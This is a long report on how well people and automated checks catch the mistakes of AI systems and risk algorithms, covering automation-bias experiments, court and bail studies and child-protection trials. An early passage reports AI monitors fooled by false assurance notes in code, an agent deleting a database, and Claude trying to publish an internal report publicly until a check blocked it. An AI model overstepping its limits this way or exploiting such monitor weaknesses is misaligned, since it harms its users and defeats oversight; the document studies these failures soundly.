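Telling models to treat the notes as unverified claims raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new code the improvement was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate step was more reliable. The model first checks each note against the code, then assesses the code in a second request with the refuted notes marked as false. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which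 was not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and tested pieces of code in isolation, so the size of the effect may differ in real systems. Their results still suggest that a company using one AI system to check another should pay particular attention to reports that everything is fine. For a related reason, Anthropic's automatic check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

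### Alternatives to reading every line

People can safely read less if something else will reveal a mistake or undo it. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check on each edit, because version-control software keeps the earlier versions. Lemkin recovered the deleted database for a similar reason. Relying on recovery fails when an action's effects can't be undone. In another session at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public website after a private upload failed, and the automatic check blocked it. Deleting the page later would not have helped if somebody had already copied it.

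Developers can also test a program by running it on examples with known answers, which can reveal errors that a reader would miss. But tests cover only the situations someone has thought of. If the same agent writes both the program and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

A company studied by He and colleagues greatly expanded AI review without a rise in the share of reverts. This offers some support for automation, though the study can't show whether the AI reviewers were the reason. Anthropic's experiment gives more direct evidence because it compared people and an automatic check on the same dangerous commands.

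Software can do part of the checking of court filings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compare AI's work with actual records. Software with access to such records can confirm within seconds that a case exists and search its text for a quotation. The list of errors in Feldman's first brief included at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words he quoted, and such software can easily find both kinds of error.

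Judging whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is harder to automate than checking that the case exists. Hicks warns that AI's mistakes include arguments that hurt the client without being obvious, which a search for fake citations would not catch. The lawyer with 60 citations would still have to spend ten hours reading the cases, the work that made skipping the check so tempting.

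## Experiments on people checking AI advice

Court cases and inquiries mostly record checks that failed, and rarely the wrong flags that a careful officer caught. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. They can also compare people who use AI with people working alone and with the AI alone.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment. On a test where individual scores have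 a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 points and 2.3 points.

Both results can be true because the AI was often better than the people it was helping. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Always believing whichever is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
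| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is a rough ceiling on accuracy, assuming that people and AI make their mistakes independently. On the hotel reviews, AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still four points more accurate. On the birds, people were better than the AI to begin with and came close to the ceiling with its help.

The pooled results show the same split. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

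Simple arithmetic may also explain part of it. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 50 errors and adds 45, which slightly improves the results. If a new version is right in 990 cases, a reviewer with the same skill fixes five errors and adds about 50, which makes the results worse.

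The results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

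These results alone don't justify removing the reviewer. The researchers knew afterwards whether the people or the AI had done better, but an office would have to know this in advance. Using the higher of the two measured scores as the benchmark also sets it slightly too high, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Where law or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is with people working alone. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular office.

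The collection ends in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about chatbots. AI has improved a lot since then. If the pattern holds, people working with AI should now be more likely to do worse than the AI alone on the same tasks, even while doing better than people without AI.

A later trial fits this prediction. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it alone. The doctors may have prompted it badly, or they may have under-relied on it by dismissing correct suggestions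 that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

### Experts given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

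| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two for the 40 mammograms. The suggestions were right for 70% of them, so the less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group did about as well as it would have by copying. Experience helped, but even the best group misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

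Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Right suggestions presumably helped, so wrong ones may explain only part of that difference. If the radiologists would have been right 60% of the time with no suggestion, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

An AI system can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using AI. These professional readers made errors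 of omission like those in Skitka's flight simulation.

Such a loss can still be worth accepting if the AI misses few cancers. If it misses 10% of them, a 32-point drop on those cases lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. A gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset that loss.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from over-trusting it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

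Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received advice with errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases differed by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

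Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than no advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested warning cues with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

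This over-reliance may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers told some doctors that wrong advice came from an AI and told others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy about equally.

### An AI with its own mistakes

In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions*, the advice, including its mistakes, came from a working AI model. Twenty-eight experts looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimate in view. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from collections it had not trained on.

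The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. But in about 7% of AI-assisted assessments, or roughly 39 of 560, the experts switched from a right assessment to a wrong one. An assessment counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. Under time pressure, the estimates that resulted from these switches were further from the truth.

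*Stuck on Suggestions* also measures how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. They gave it somewhat more weight under time pressure. Experts with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI's estimate.

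The paper calls this anchoring bias, which seems too harsh. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a sensible way to reduce error, and the paper cites research that treats a weight of about half as generally rational. The experts went wrong by giving weight to the AI on images where it was far off. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who first guessed 26% could easily guess 24% in the second session without any advice. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens.

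### Errors that a reviewer can't see

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether reviewers catch at least the biggest mistakes. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, each predicted how 20 American pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test, from 0 to 100, based on nine facts such as family background and favourite subject. They received a recommended prediction from a statistical model or from another person. Of the participants, 184 could change the recommendation, while the other 108 had to accept it.

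Participants changed 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60% of those that were at least 26 places off. Their changes averaged 11.3 places for the smaller errors and 9.6 for the larger ones. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 places on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had no choice. They were still more confident in their predictions than the other group was.

The reviewers did fail as an "emergency brake", as Sele and Chugunova conclude, but they had no way of knowing when to intervene. They saw the same nine facts the model used and got no feedback. The largest errors concerned pupils whose results didn't match their profiles, such as one who looked average on paper and came near the top, so nothing on the screen would have made the recommendation look odd. The loss of accuracy was also small, at 0.6 places. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers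 need information the software lacks than that they are careless.

Discrimination in AI advice can be hard to see. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes a study for the European Commission in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

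Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 equally qualified women. A manager who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether she is among the 15 who would have been recommended at the men's rate, because the system also rejected 40 men. Anyone who compares the totals can see the problem, but the professionals in the study made individual decisions, so they would have had trouble noticing it.

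Changing the software worked better than relying on the reviewer, but the fair system reduced only gender bias, not nationality bias, and people's own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews and workshops, participants often put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that some did not know whether correcting discrimination was part of their job.

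### The Swedish screening trial

The largest success was a trial with real patients in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination, decided whether one radiologist or two would read it, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

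Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next one. These occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that test. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

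Most of the rise in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have done harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or count cancers that would never have caused harm. But detection improved for invasive cancers and not for the earliest kind, which has not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so the extra cancers are less likely to have been mostly harmless.

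Gommers and colleagues compared two whole procedures, so the detection rates don't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI or accepted its mistakes. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because the software gave them a low score, as in the eye-tracking study. If so, the procedure with AI still found more cancers overall. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt AI, this overall result matters more than how often its staff follow bad suggestions.

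### Reviewing default judgments

A court can enter a default judgment when the person being sued never responds. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who look for mistakes in the creditor's claim. They review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages about 55 pages.

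In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over; 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount; and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to fix before judgment.

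The researchers then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. The assistant checks seven legal requirements and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, with a short explanation. It also quotes the passages it relied on and links to the page. Before the model writes its explanation, ordinary software looks for each quotation in the file and discards any it can't find. This step removes invented quotations like those that have embarrassed many lawyers, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant or incomplete.

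To test it, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students using it. Unlike the doctors with GPT-4, students using the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone, though not significantly better.

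The assistant helped the students avoid both kinds of mistake. Of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, students working alone caught 11 and students with the assistant caught 17. For errors that a creditor could fix, the assistant mainly reduced false alarms. Students with the assistant correctly accepted 82% of the valid cases, compared with 69% without it.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some that students working alone avoided. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct advice. The assistant showed no benefit for one requirement, the debtor's address. Students using it caught 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than those without it, though this difference means very little with so few defects.

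The students had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and a checklist that the staff do not normally use. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have stopped them. Students working without AI rejected many more bad cases than the court did, so some of the improvement on the court's record does not require AI. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, and they might stop opening the quotations after six months without seeing a mistake.

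### Why the results differ

The person made the final decision in the successful studies, but also in most of the unsuccessful ones. The systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected performed worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the person made the final decision in more than 95% of them. Giving a person the final decision therefore can't explain why some studies succeeded and others didn't.

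The effort of checking probably matters more. A law student can click on a quotation and see within seconds whether it contains the date of the last payment. Finding that date without help could mean searching dozens of pages. In an open-ended diagnosis, checking the AI's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors find abnormalities in images but did not improve their diagnostic reasoning in the GPT-4 trial. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and it doesn't fit the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists were also looking at images but did badly.

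Those radiologists, however, received a suggested category for the whole mammogram from a system that was wrong 30% of the time. A suggested category gives the radiologist an answer to accept, whereas software that marks a spot gives them a place to look. The Swedish software also directed attention, by sending some examinations to a second radiologist. This changed how the hospital used its staff's time, so the software could help even if no radiologist ever overruled it.

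The AI's accuracy relative to the person's also matters. The court assistant was only about four points more accurate than the students, and the two tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. GPT-4 was 18 points more accurate than the doctors working alone. With a gap that large, a doctor who overrules the AI will usually be wrong, and doctors would improve mainly by following it more often. By contrast, the suggestions in the radiologist study were 70% accurate, so a person using them had to reject nearly a third.

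Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing tasks so that AI does only the parts where it is clearly better. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of people or AI alone, but the gain was far from statistically significant.

### Do experiments exaggerate over-reliance?

Experiments that plant many errors exaggerate the total damage from wrong advice. Half the cases given to the doctors in Pakistan contained wrong advice, and the doctors' scores fell by 14 points. If only 5% of cases had contained wrong advice and the doctors had reacted in the same way, their scores would have fallen by 1.4 points.

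At a realistic error rate of 5%, if the radiologists behaved as before, their mistakes on mammograms with wrong suggestions would lower accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Their disagreements with correct suggestions would lower it by 17 to 19 points. Some of those disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories, where experts often differ, so they might matter little to patients. Still, it is odd to treat the experiment purely as evidence of over-reliance when the radiologists rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

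A high error rate in an experiment could also make people more careful than they would be at work. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has a good chance of noticing a problem, while one who sees a single wrong suggestion in 200 may have no warning before it. So people might follow a larger share of the wrong suggestions in practice than in the experiment, even though the total damage is lower.

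Researchers also choose which errors to plant, and they have a reason to choose plausible ones, because an experiment reveals little if everyone spots the error. The pathology and court studies avoid this problem by using mistakes that AI systems actually made. Their results look milder, but the pathology study's 7% is a share of all assessments. If, for example, the experts were first right and then saw wrong advice in 20% of assessments, they switched to the wrong answer in about a third of those.

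Professionals lack some of their usual safeguards when they judge invented cases. A doctor reading a written case can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague who knows the family. People can also behave unusually with real cases that researchers have selected. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

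| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists did not know how many of the women had cancer, but they apparently realised that many did and became much more suspicious. The AI was set for ordinary screening, and its advice brought their level of suspicion closer to normal. As a result, they detected 23 fewer cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms. Neither figure would apply in a clinic, where radiologists would have been less suspicious to begin with. The radiologists in the test also couldn't see earlier images or the women's medical histories, which may explain part of the change from the original screening.

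Low stakes probably increase over-reliance, but participants also know that researchers are watching and usually have no other work waiting, which may reduce it. The law students had ten quiet minutes for a job that court staff do in four. Records of real overrides by judges and caseworkers avoid these problems, but they often lack a known right answer to check the decisions against.

The experiments are good evidence that experienced professionals can follow bad advice even when they have the training to know better, but they don't reliably show how often this happens at work. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should show whether staff with real caseloads keep catching the assistant's mistakes once they are used to it.

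## What happened when judges and caseworkers could overrule an algorithm

In August 2018, a judge in Kentucky set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to McKay's *Who decides* (2025). Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public until then. Because this man was in jail, nobody can know whether he would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released.

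Real overrides are much harder to judge than laboratory ones because court records can't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge detains ten of them. Of the 90 who go free, 12 miss a court date or get arrested again. If the algorithm had decided alone, the total would have been between 12 and 22. Detaining the ten may therefore have prevented as many as ten cases of misconduct, or it may have prevented none and jailed them all unnecessarily.

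Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Guessing at the missing outcomes doesn't solve it, because the result depends on the guess. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated what share of bail judges did worse than an algorithm under the two most extreme assumptions about the people the judges had detained. The share was 98% if all of those people would have behaved well, and zero if all of them would have committed misconduct.

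 A range that wide is useless, so they needed a way to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report that scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, based on facts such as age and past arrests. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

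The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. Out of every 1,000 defendants, they detained about 100 whom the algorithm would have released and released about 86 whom it would have detained.

A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may be more cautious, not worse at judging risk. To separate caution from skill, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores.

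Some of that 80% had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody with a low score, that judge's cases would show how often low-scoring defendants misbehave when released, including those whom other judges detained. Where no judge released everybody, the researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

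### Most judges did worse

On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

The comparison with random choice gets the most attention, but it is much less reliable than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% figure has a standard error of six points and barely changed when the researchers drew the lines differently.

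Angelova and colleagues also estimate that if the city had released everyone, 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. Although the rate among released people would have been lower, total misconduct would have been higher, because judges released only 83% of defendants. Their decisions led to about 13.2 cases of misconduct for every 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have led to about 14.7 and kept 17 more people out of jail.

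### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this wasn't just luck. But the data were too noisy to show reliably which judges were better than the algorithm. To study how the better judges differed, the researchers put every judge who was less than 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm into a "high-skill" group. Because this cutoff is generous, the group probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm.

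High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges. Experience, a law degree, political party and a past career as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Both groups also responded in much the same way to the facts that the algorithm used, but they differed in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

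Low-skill judges also overreacted to unrelated news. After a different defendant was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the rate for high-skill judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

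High-skill judges ordered conditions such as drug treatment and supervision more often, while the others relied more on cash bail. If treatment stops somebody from reoffending, the judge who ordered it gets a lower misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who would reoffend. Preventing misconduct this way is still a good reason to value the judge's discretion.

### Recommendations and blame

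A judge who wrongly releases someone may end up in the news, but wrongful detentions are almost never discovered. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that an algorithm can change a judge's decision by changing who gets the blame, even if it gives the judge no new information.

Court officers in Kentucky scored defendants with a 12-question checklist and told judges whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, so there was an unusual chance to test the effect of the recommendation itself. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without cash bail, so following the recommendation would have required far more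 leniency than they were used to.

Albright compared about 131,000 decisions before and after the law. A score of 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high, so defendants just below and just above the cutoff were very similar, but only those below it received the lenient recommendation. After the law, lenient decisions rose by about 40% for defendants just below the cutoff, relative to those above it.

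The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the rise could have come from judges using it in cases where they otherwise would not have. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. These are relative increases, so a 35% rise would take a rate from 20% to 27%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low risk.

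In Albright's model, a judge sets cash bail if:

chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose cash bail leads to detention half the time, detaining someone brings the judge one unit of criticism, and misconduct after a lenient decision brings five. The judge will set cash bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to be lenient halves the criticism for misconduct, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge's opinion of each defendant hasn't changed.

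The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Either of these would also have made them more lenient. The study does show that people can follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without trusting its predictions more.

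Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before they faced a competitive election. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the election, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges may also override an algorithm because they have goals it wasn't designed to serve. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores did affect sentences. Offenders who narrowly qualified to be recommended for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who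 narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Yet fewer than half of the people with that recommendation got the alternative. Total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Once judges had the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

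But in the courts where the scores seemed to influence decisions most, racial disparities grew, partly because judges used their discretion to be more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Unlike the algorithms described so far, one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, malfunctioned. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls need an investigation. From August 2016, the algorithm gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each case. For some of the highest scores, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

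A technical fault turned some of the data behind the scores into zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a case that should have been in the top group however low its displayed score was.

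Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the system marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake. They do not seem to have realised that the system had a fault, even while they were correcting for it in individual cases.

Staff seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several, as the county wanted. They weren't ignoring it. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 71% of the cases that belonged in the top group, up from 58%, and investigations of low-risk cases fell. This before-and-after comparison is needed because a family that should have had a high score would often sound worrying on the phone as well, so even staff who ignored the scores completely would have investigated it more often.

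De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the allegations and look up the family's records, which correctly showed the missing information. The staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. People hired later might be worse at noticing when a score makes no sense.

### Trials in child protection and parole

Two randomised trials have since tested whether risk scores help child-protection staff who can ignore them. In Grimon and Mills's *Better Together* (2025), teams in a US county decided which reports to investigate and could see a risk score for a random selection of the 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries were 29% (6 percentage points) lower among children whose teams could see the score.

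The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that they used the score instead of piecing together a family's history themselves, so they paid more attention to what the caller had just reported. This is a surprising use of a risk score, but it makes sense if the score covers a family's past well and leaves out its current situation.

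The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They found that staff who had the score did at least as well as the algorithm would have alone, though the estimates in the January 2025 version of their paper were imprecise. In the August 2025 revision, they state more firmly that people with the score outperformed the algorithm.

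*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors in this trial did respond to high scores. Children at greatest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the rest. Reports of further maltreatment fell. Both trials show that access to a score can help, but neither shows whether a typical override was a good decision.

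The state of Georgia uses an algorithm to recommend how closely to supervise people on parole, and officers can choose a stricter or looser level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for about a quarter of them.

| | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
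| Officer followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Officer chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Officer chose looser supervision | 941 | 63% |

The groups differed in other ways, so Assamidanov and Powell used differences between officers to estimate the effect of the overrides themselves. Stricter supervision reduced reoffending, and looser supervision had no significant effect. They take this as a sign that officers know things the algorithm doesn't. They may be right, but stricter supervision might have helped anyone near the boundary, even people picked at random. The method also depends on people being assigned to officers by chance, and Assamidanov and Powell note that parole agencies often don't assign them that way.

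### When overrides are worth having

The bail study suggests that people override software too often in ordinary cases, while the Allegheny study suggests that being able to override it is valuable when it breaks. Both can be true of the same office. Suppose overrides add five wrong decisions in a normal month but prevent 100 in a month when the software has a serious fault. Overrides then reduce wrong decisions overall if such faults happen more than about once in 21 months. An office that measured its overrides only in normal months would conclude that it should ban them.

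But people can only provide this protection if they have information the software doesn't. Hotline staff had the call and the original records. The bail judges mostly had the same report that contained the algorithm's inputs, so they would probably also have missed a past conviction that the report left out. The Allegheny result therefore doesn't justify relying on a reviewer who sees only the score.

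### Is reoffending the right standard?

Calling a judge worse than an algorithm assumes that both have the same goal. Angelova and colleagues defend this assumption for bail because the law in the city they studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They accept that the assumption would not hold for sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several goals at once.

Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers even when deciding bail, whatever the rules say. If they are right, earlier studies have counted some deliberate leniency as bad prediction and overstated what courts would gain by following algorithms.

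Angelova and colleagues answer the point about age fairly well. When they compared judges with the algorithm separately for younger and older defendants, a large majority of judges still did worse, which mercy towards the young can't explain. When they split defendants by race, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Giving more weight to serious crimes than to missed hearings also made little difference.

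These tests can't cover every motive. A judge might release a single parent with a 25% risk of misconduct but detain someone with a 20% risk and no children. This is a mistake under that city's law and by the study's measure, but many people wouldn't call it one. The study is therefore better evidence of whether judges did their job as the law defines it than of whether their decisions were good.

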